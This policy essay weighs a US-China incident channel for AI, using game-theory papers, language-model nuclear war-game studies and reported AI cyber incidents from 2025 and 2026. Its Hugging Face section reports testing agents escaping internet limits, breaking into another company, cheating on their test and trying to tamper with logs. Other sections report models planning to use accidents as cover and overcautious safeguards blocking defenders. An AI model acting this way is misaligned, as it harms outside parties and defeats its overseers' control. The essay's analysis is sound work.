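In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence before anyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) answers the argument for such a race but starts from the same assumptions. It accepts that the first state to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

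The paper derives three reasons not to race from these assumptions. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. An AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. And even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would have enough power to end democracy at home.

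Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does but does not want to hold back alone. In their invented payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

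If p is the probability that the other side will hold back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in the other. If a leader valued winning alone more than mutual restraint, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance from the rival would help. A president who trusted his engineers to keep control of the AI and doubted that China could stop him might have that preference. Katzke and Futerman therefore disagree with their opponents mainly about how dangerous it would be to win. Talks might help leaders see that danger,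 but leaders could also learn of it at home. By Gewirtz's account, a briefing from an American company changed minds in the Trump administration.

Another of their examples shows more clearly what talks might achieve. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead. If credible evidence from Beijing lowered that 20 per cent to 5, the United States would do better to hold back.

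Other theorists have reached similar conclusions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Verification is harder than the model's payoffs suggest. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. They concede that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail this test, because military and civilian systems look alike and both armies and businesses use them widely. R Street makes a similar objection. Katzke and Futerman think a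 superintelligence project would be easier to detect, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. But companies already build enormous data centres for commercial models, and a satellite image does not show what the chips inside are doing. They also acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

Their argument depends on each side knowing whether its rival is keeping a promise. Knowing how good the rival's AI is raises the danger in the 2013 model, so it may be safer for each side not to know that. Inspectors would struggle to separate the two kinds of information, because counting the chips in a data centre to check compliance would also tell them a good deal about capability.

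### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff in which fear, rather than trust, restrains states. A state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would try to stop the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly tampering with the training of its models. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then to missile strikes, and finally to wider hostilities. Knowing this, no state would try for a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

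The paper claims that this standoff keeps the peace "without lengthy treaty negotiations", because states only have to recognise the situation they are in. But several of the measures it recommends for maintaining the standoff would be hard to arrange without talks. It says each side should understand the other's ladder of escalation, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one, and that the two should reach formal understandings not to fortify their data centres. It also recommends inspections and even joint off-switches. It points out that nuclear deterrence needed similar maintenance, including the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Its argument is therefore more about how to make talks succeed than how to avoid them, because a state that can threaten sabotage has the leverage to demand inspections.

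This view has the advantage of not depending on goodwill. It also explains why a government might accept inspections it would otherwise refuse, since they could spare its data centres from attack. But it makes the problem of mistaken attacks worse. The paper recommends developing cyberattacks that can spoil a training run, and notes that such runs are already unpredictable, which helps hide the attacker. If both governments prepared such attacks, each would have reason to suspect the other whenever its own systems failed. An incident channel would be little help, because neither government would believe the other's denials if both had a policy of secret sabotage.

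Deterrence also depends on each side knowing what will provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but there is no agreed sign that an AI project has become intolerable. Two governments that had never discussed the threshold could easily set it at different points.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

None of these theories is backed by data on how people behave in an AI crisis. Since 2024 researchers have used language models as substitutes for human players, partly because the models are cheap and partly because armed forces may come to rely on them for advice. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Payne also reports that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts when Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the two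 in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes a more cautious passage, which states that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change a good deal with the scenario. Both 2024 studies tested models that are now obsolete.

Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

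On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then signalled what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible learned that this was an accident.

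At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent involved threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

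The rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further each turn gained territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. In the instructions, Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios he warned that an opportunity might not come again. The games therefore show that these models will escalate when escalation is a good way to win. They are weaker evidence of what the models would advise a real government to do.

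The models' signals are more relevant to crisis communication. The models did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its less violent moves, but went further than it had announced in most of its more violent ones. Its honest messages in calm periods were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a crisis.

Messages that the other side believed did not always reduce tension, either. When Claude played itself, both players had high credibility, and the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were also credible to each other, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and displays. Each result comes from a single game, but they fit the common-sense view that credibility helps when a rival promises restraint and not when it makes threats.

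Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and they come closest to the situation an AI incident channel is meant for. In the private reasoning that Payne quotes, the models often treated their own accidents as an opportunity. GPT-5.2 planned to use one to look unpredictable, Gemini planned to exploit its new reputation for recklessness, and Claude considered using an accident as cover for a deliberate threat. A human leader might be tempted in the same way, though advocates of a channel tend to assume that a government whose system has gone wrong will want its rival to know.

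Deadlines also changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models, but with a deadline it won six of eight and became far more willing to use nuclear weapons. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with. Still, a government that tested an AI adviser only in slow exercises might get very different advice when a president had minutes to decide.

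Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. Small changes to the set-up can matter as much as the choice of model. In a different war game, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that violent escalation fell by more than 80 per cent when researchers either made the model's output less random or prompted it to reflect. With the prompt, the model took no nuclear actions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* points out that all of Payne's games were in English, and the three models he tested were all American, so a Chinese model working in Chinese might play differently.

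### An experiment that varied the channel

Every game in Payne's simulation had signals, so the simulation cannot show what difference signals made. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared games with and without messages. In each round, two language models chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The best result for a player was to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The program stopped after ten rounds, but the players did not know how many there would be.

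Chupilkin ran 20 games with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model) in every version of the experiment. War broke out in 65 per cent of two-player games without messages and 42.5 per cent of those with messages. It broke out in 81.3 per cent of three-player games without messages. When the players knew there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

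The timing of the wars casts doubt on Chupilkin's view that the improvement came from signalling and reciprocity. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence for a channel than it first appears.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 80 | 80 |
| Games that ended in war | 52 | 34 |
| Wars that began in the first round | 51 | 33 |
| Games still peaceful after the first round | 29 | 47 |
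| Wars that began later | 1 | 1 |
| Wars in which both players attacked | 27 | 7 |
| Wars in which only one attacked | 25 | 27 |

Players could read each other's messages only from the second round. By then, all but one of the wars in each group had already started. Games still at peace after the first round almost always stayed peaceful, whether or not the players could communicate, so the messages they read made no detectable difference.

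The existence of the channel may have mattered instead. A player that expects to be able to talk later has more reason to keep the game going. That would be a real benefit, though not the one hotline advocates usually describe. Alternatively, the mention of public messages may simply have made the game sound more cooperative. Chupilkin could separate these explanations by telling some players about a channel that never delivers anything and letting others exchange messages before their first move.

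The improvement also varied by model. The war rate fell by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Gemini, but by only 5 for GPT-5, and Sonnet never attacked in either version. Almost all of the reduction was in wars that both players started at once. One-sided attacks were about as common with messages as without, so the channel did not reduce surprise attacks on peaceful players, the outcome a cautious government fears most.

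### What simulated play cannot show

Chupilkin warns that language models are not leaders or bureaucracies, and that his results are not direct evidence about how states behave. A model has no generals to overrule, no voters and no fear of dying. Its training data includes a great deal of Cold War strategy, and its choices may repeat that literature instead of showing how a person would act. The reasoning it writes on request may also not explain its choice.

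The simulations also miss the most common failure of real crisis lines, which is that one side doesn't answer. In both experiments every message arrived, even if late. After the balloon incident in 2023, China refused to take a US call. A simulation that guarantees delivery can show how a player uses information from a rival, but not whether a government would ask for or offer it.

Neither experiment tests an AI incident. Payne's games include accidents but always allow signals, while Chupilkin varied the communication channel but included no accidents. A researcher could combine the two designs with little effort by running Payne's accidents with and without a line that delivers messages before the next move. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends language model testing to arms control, which is a different question from how rivals handle an accident.

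Experiments on people would be more persuasive. Chupilkin cites one from 2011, *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* by Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter, which examined whether messages that cost nothing to send can deter an opponent. Such messages are closer to threats than to explanations of a malfunction, so the claim that a US-China channel would make an AI incident less dangerous seems to lack a direct test. An exercise could test it by giving some teams of officials a line to the other side and others none. It should also include a group whose calls go unanswered. If those officials did worse than the ones with no line because they took the silence as a sign of guilt, an unreliable channel could be more dangerous than none.

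## AI cyber incidents that crossed borders in 2025 and 2026

Unlike players in a simulated crisis, who always know their opponent, the victims in several of the serious AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 did not know who had attacked them. In one case, the company responsible did not know either. These incidents show when someone first had information worth sending, which is the earliest any government could have sent a warning. They cannot show how well a US-China channel for AI incidents would perform, because the two countries had no working one at the time.

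### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and running software. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the users were trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it found, told affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities it does not name. It made the case public on 13 November and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It did not say when the campaign began.

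Anthropic claimed that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. According to its full report, people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. The percentage therefore measures AI's share of the labour rather than its control over the campaign. People made the decisions that would matter to a diplomat, and nobody could plausibly have called the campaign an accident.

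There are reasons to doubt the figure itself. Anthropic treats the speed of the requests as proof that the AI was working autonomously, but ordinary hacking scripts are fast too. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of that speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

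The attribution is harder to assess because Anthropic published almost none of the evidence for it. Some security researchers complained that the report named no victims and gave other defenders no technical traces to search for. Anthropic had something to gain from the report because it sells AI for cyber defence and supports tighter export controls on China, but it also had to admit that its own product had helped the spies. Beijing rejected the accusation and repeated its usual statement that China opposes hacking.

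If the hackers worked for the Chinese state, as Anthropic said, a warning line to Beijing would have been useless or harmful. Chinese officials would have learned only how much the Americans had discovered, and they could have told the hackers before Anthropic finished closing their accounts. If the hackers were freelancers, Chinese police might have been able to find them, but Washington would have had to hand over evidence. The 2015 cyber agreement had already provided a hotline for problems with such requests for help.

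### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York company with French founders that lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents gained unrestricted access to the internet, which they were not supposed to have, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test.

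Most of the dates in the table below come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from its own account, as relayed by Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time it disclosed it publicly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
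|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and, by 26 May, get around limits on internet access | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents taking the hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal software service, and responders find that agents had taken control of it; OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing | Responders, though the leaders in charge do not grasp what the agents' messages mean |
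| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, and the company cuts them off | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | Neither company knows that OpenAI's agents did it |
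| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the link, and it tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | The public |

OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents that had entered Hugging Face's production systems were its own. Until then, the US government could not have explained the attack to anybody, because the only company that could explain it did not know its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the more damaging point that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. No hotline could have prevented the attack, but the staff on call might have if they had stopped the test in June.

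The two companies found the answer within a day of comparing records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also seen the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

The agents' purpose took longer to establish. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to the contractor's summary of their findings (Greenblatt,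 2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, some had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese company's servers to look for the exam answers, its engineers would have found tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend by an agent running on an unknown model, which is what Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes at Hugging Face. They would also have found stolen passwords and connections to American servers. Any sign of altered logs would have looked like a person's attempt to hide the intrusion, and very few investigators would have guessed that the intruder was trying to cheat on an exam.

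That is close to Xiao's scenario, in which a rival mistakes an AI accident for an attack, and here a US-China channel might have helped. Hugging Face announced the break-in after three days, and OpenAI could contact it directly. A Chinese company might have reported the break-in only to the security services, and might have needed permission to show its records to an American company. Officials on both sides could have arranged for the companies to compare records, but not before 20 July unless China had asked first and the US government had known which laboratory to call.

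### A Chinese model on the defending side

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had first tried to use closed American models to defend itself. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team turned to an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the American safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The Chinese model, GLM 5.2 from Z.ai of Beijing, rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 events. The team ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so the records, which included stolen passwords, never left the company.

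Delangue has a commercial interest in open models because his company distributes them, but his account still complicates the American argument that Chinese open models are mainly a danger. A model that does not refuse requests about hacking will help defenders respond to attacks as well as help attackers. The problem could also be solved without relying on China, since OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted defenders.

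### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia later said the agent had breached a government portal for health data, according to VOA. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Only the months of the incident and its discovery are known, so the delays can't be given exactly. OpenAI took at least a month to find out what its agent had done, then between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. In total, it took between 72 and 101 days for the Australian government to learn that an American company's software had been in one of its systems. Thirteen days after OpenAI told Australia, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at the Security Council and called for fast, shared incident reporting.

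The delay in alerting Australia came from OpenAI, which first failed to notice the incident and then did not report it promptly. Australia is one of the United States' closest allies and shares intelligence with it every day, so an American official, once informed, could easily have warned Canberra. A US-China line would also depend on companies noticing and reporting incidents. For that reason, Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents.

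Communication could be worse with China. American officials might hesitate to tell Beijing that an American AI agent had been inside a Chinese hospital database, and Chinese officials might not believe that it got there by mistake. The Australian case gives a rough minimum for how long such news can take to pass between allies when the company is slow to discover and report the incident.

### French freezers and Bessent's claim about Chinese models

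On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature in commercial fridges and freezers across France. They reached about 700 sites, mostly supermarkets, and ruined food worth millions of euros. At least 15 fires broke out. On 9 November French officials blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Microsoft had privately connected Iran to the attack at least two weeks earlier. Iran denies any role, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026).

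Three days after the French announcement, Scott Bessent said at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the attack "was a Chinese model". He offered no public technical evidence, according to *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party. The article quotes a professor who calls such accusations politically driven, but it attributes Bessent's words to a Bloomberg report.

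The published French evidence does not support Bessent's claim. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) describes a five-page report by France's cyber agencies and intelligence services, which linked the attack to the Shahid Kaveh unit through its digital infrastructure, its resemblance to the unit's earlier operations and traces of Farsi. The closest thing to a Chinese connection is a Chinese-made scanning tool that the hackers used to find internet-connected fridges, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. Bessent may have had this tool in mind, but it is not an AI model. He may also have seen secret intelligence.

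It isn't clear that the hackers needed AI. Security experts told Reuters that the attack looked easy, and the company behind many of the fridges said that several were obsolete or running outdated software. A Chinese model could have helped with some of the work, but so could an American one.

On 20 November Bessent went further, saying on CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. Taken literally, this is wrong about the two best-documented cases of the previous fifteen months, in which the attacking agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Attackers probably do use China's open-weight models, though, since no company can close an attacker's account.

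That makes Bessent's claim very hard to check. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the hackers were using its service, where it could see their requests. When a hacker runs a downloaded model on his own computer, neither its developer nor the Chinese government receives a record of his requests, so the government could not confirm or refute the accusation through an incident channel even if it wanted to. Checking it would require seizing the hacker's machine or finding traces of the model in his tools.

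The French case led to one example of useful advice crossing borders, though not through a formal channel. On 28 October China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, published an article about the spoiled food, advising Chinese readers to choose strong passwords and keep industrial equipment off the open internet. In November a second wave of attacks hit more than 100 establishments in Europe and affected fridges at French blood banks. Investigators had not attributed the November attacks on supermarkets in ten other European countries when The Irish Times published its account.

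### The American outages of November 2026

A series of failures in mid-November looked for a few days like a possible attack on the United States. A nationwide halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights, and a Microsoft outage affected hundreds of millions of users worldwide, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Banks and the National Security Agency's internal network also had trouble. Trump faced pressure over these failures when he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, according to NPR in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

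On 18 November, the day before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the top US intelligence official said the outages were separate and resulted from maintenance and technical changes, not from a coordinated attack or state action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*. Trump also called them "individual events" in an interview quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*.

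AI may have contributed indirectly. Security experts told Reuters that the outages were probably linked to companies rushing to fix software flaws, which AI tools now find much faster. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, states this link as fact. The explanation is plausible, but the intelligence official's statement, as reported, mentions only maintenance and technical changes. Nothing on the public record connects the outages to Chinese models or hackers.

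A channel could have helped modestly that week by letting American officials tell Beijing privately that they did not suspect China, much as General Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart in 2020. Asking Beijing whether it was responsible would have been less useful, because China would have said no whether or not it was guilty. The evidence that mattered was in the maintenance records of American companies.

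### Telling an accident from an attack

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that a channel would deal with accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The difference is clear after an investigation, but in the first days the victim has only records of activity on its own machines and can rarely determine intent from them.

| Incident | Cause, as far as it is known | When someone could first have given a useful explanation |
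|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | State attack, by Anthropic's account; China denies it | Within about ten days of detection; the start date is not public |
| Hugging Face | Accident during testing | Nine days after the agents entered its production systems |
| Medicare portal | Apparently an accident | At least a month after the event |
| French freezers | State attack, by France's account; Iran denies it | Within about 15 days, when Microsoft privately suspected Iran |
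| US outages | Maintenance and technical changes, by the US government's account | About a week after they began |

An investigator has to work out which computers an attack came from, who controlled them and what that person wanted, and the evidence on each point can be misleading. OpenAI's agents used accounts and services belonging to uninvolved people, so the trail led to those people first. Traces of a language can hint at who the attacker is, but a hacker can plant them. Malware that disrupted the organisers' computers during the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues that pointed to North Korea, but the US Justice Department later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

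States also disguise their operations as crime. French officials said Shahid Kaveh worked through many front groups posing as vigilantes. Criminals have begun to use the same AI tools as spies. Earlier in 2025, one criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, a campaign Anthropic calls "vibe hacking". In either case, a victim would have seen fast, automated theft.

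A warning line is most useful for accidents and crimes because both governments usually want the same result. After an accident, the responsible side can explain how to stop the system and what it may have taken. In criminal cases, the victims are often in one country and the suspects or their servers in the other. The governments' aims differ if one is protecting the suspects, but such a case is closer to a state operation than a crime.

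The sender must also be willing to give a warning before it fully understands an incident, because a government that waited for certainty would send its warning long after the other side had decided what had happened. OpenAI could tell Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably involved, but it needed another 37 days to publish its full report. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a thorough investigation of such an incident can take weeks or months, though a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

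### Deliberate state operations

A government that has ordered an attack has little reason to report it. If the Chinese state was behind the campaign that Anthropic found, reporting it in September 2025 would have ended an operation that was still producing intelligence. The United States also spies on Chinese networks and would be no more likely to report its own operations. The victim also has reason to stay quiet, because the attacker can learn from a detailed complaint which methods to change.

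The Hugging Face case may even make deliberate attacks easier to excuse. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. A government that blamed an intrusion on runaway software would have sounded implausible before July 2026, but it can now cite a precedent. The language models in Payne's simulation exploited genuine accidents, and a government could also fabricate one.

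Investigators can at least test such an excuse, because a real accident leaves records inside the laboratory, such as the purpose of the test, the alerts it set off and when someone stopped it. OpenAI had all of these, its records matched its victim's, and it let outsiders examine how the agents had behaved. But even an honest government might refuse to show anything comparable. The Chinese military would not let American investigators spend six days in one of its laboratories after a genuine accident, and the National Security Agency would not admit Chinese investigators.

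An attacker might want to report a deliberate attack if it spreads beyond its target. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. In such a case, the attacking government could tell others how to stop the malware without admitting that it had released it, and would have a selfish reason to do so if its own economy was at risk. NotPetya's victims included Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, but the Russian government gave no such warning.

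## The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had said publicly whether the incident channel they agreed on in September was open, who would answer a message on it, or what kind of event would prompt one. The agreement came out of trade negotiations, and the trade negotiators are still in charge of it.

### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments described their plans differently from the start. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from nonstate actors, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. On 19 May, in answer to a question, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue. In Xinhua's report, he mentioned promoting AI and improving its governance, but not nonstate actors. Washington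 issued no matching statement, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready to talk.

Over the summer there were rumours that China would send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. China instead sent He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads its trade talks with the United States. On 20 September he met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for several hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. The agenda covered AI, tariffs and critical minerals. Chinese state media mentioned AI at the end of a long sentence about trade, which the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reproduced in *中美經貿磋商登場 陸官媒稱雙方就AI有關問題展開對話*.

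Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents, according to 聯合新聞網's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*. The same article quotes Greer as saying that export controls did not come up in the discussion of AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline. He hoped they would begin work on protocols for the main risks, including agents that escape control, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

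In May, Bessent was worried about third parties getting hold of powerful models. The American aim had since widened to include a line for reporting runaway agents, which is more awkward because each government would have to admit to accidents at its own companies. The change was probably a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which Bessent discussed in the same interview and blamed on OpenAI's management.

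Beijing accepted the American proposal within days, far faster than the history of military hotlines suggested. An AI channel does not make it safer for American forces to operate near China, and a runaway American agent could reach a Chinese network as easily as a French or Australian one.

### Two texts for one agreement

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and each government then published its own summary. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026). ChinaTechNews prints the American summary's passage on AI next to the Chinese one.

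| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Stage reached | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents |

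These summaries match each other much more closely than the two that followed Geneva, so officials must have settled most of the wording together. They are also very short, and there is no deadline for opening the channel. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what a notice would contain. A few hours before the American summary appeared, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That description was still fair afterwards, since neither summary is a signed document.

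Both texts include the "benefits" of AI as well as its risks. China could use that word to bring up access to American technology, much as it used the loose agenda in Geneva to bring up chips.

Both governments know that the White House means ordinary AI by "super intelligence", so the difference in names matters less than it seems. According to the White House summary, the two leaders agreed to use that term, but it does not appear in the Chinese text. When asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump had made a similar claim before the summit, when he added "That is China's position also" to his post about leaving the technology as it was. At the White House, Xi instead spoke of a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good", as Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication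 channel' for AI incidents* (2026). These discrepancies are small, but they are a reason for caution when the only evidence of a Chinese commitment is an American description of it.

### A dialogue run by trade negotiators

On the day of the White House meeting, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had just held their "first dialogue" on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* gives the ministry's full wording, which calls it the first "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", the regular negotiations that He Lifeng and Bessent lead. That qualification makes the claim accurate, because the two countries had already held talks in Geneva more than two years earlier, which Beijing also called a first meeting. Some reports omitted the qualification. NOWnews' *川習會登場前傳好消息！中美官方證實：首度針對AI展開對話*, for example, presents the New York meeting as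 the first official exchange on AI of any kind.

The ministry said on 28 September that the dialogue would belong to the trade mechanism, that He Lifeng and Bessent would lead it, and that they had already held one session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The foreign ministry's spokesman said the same day that China was ready to continue through "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", almost exactly what Beijing had called the Geneva talks. He also repeated China's position from Geneva that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports his remarks and describes the November talks as the inaugural ones. They would be the second round if the session already held is counted, and the third if the Geneva talks are too.

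The two Chinese ministries may have used different names for the same thing. The foreign ministry, which led the delegation in Geneva, may also want to keep a claim on a subject that is now handled elsewhere. Either way, a dialogue that restarts its numbering at one does not oblige the two governments to take up the areas of risk that the Geneva delegations identified for further work.

Putting AI under the trade talks has advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent far outrank the officials who led the delegations in Geneva, and both have access to their presidents. They also meet often. The New York session was part of their eighth round of trade talks, while the Geneva dialogue met only once.

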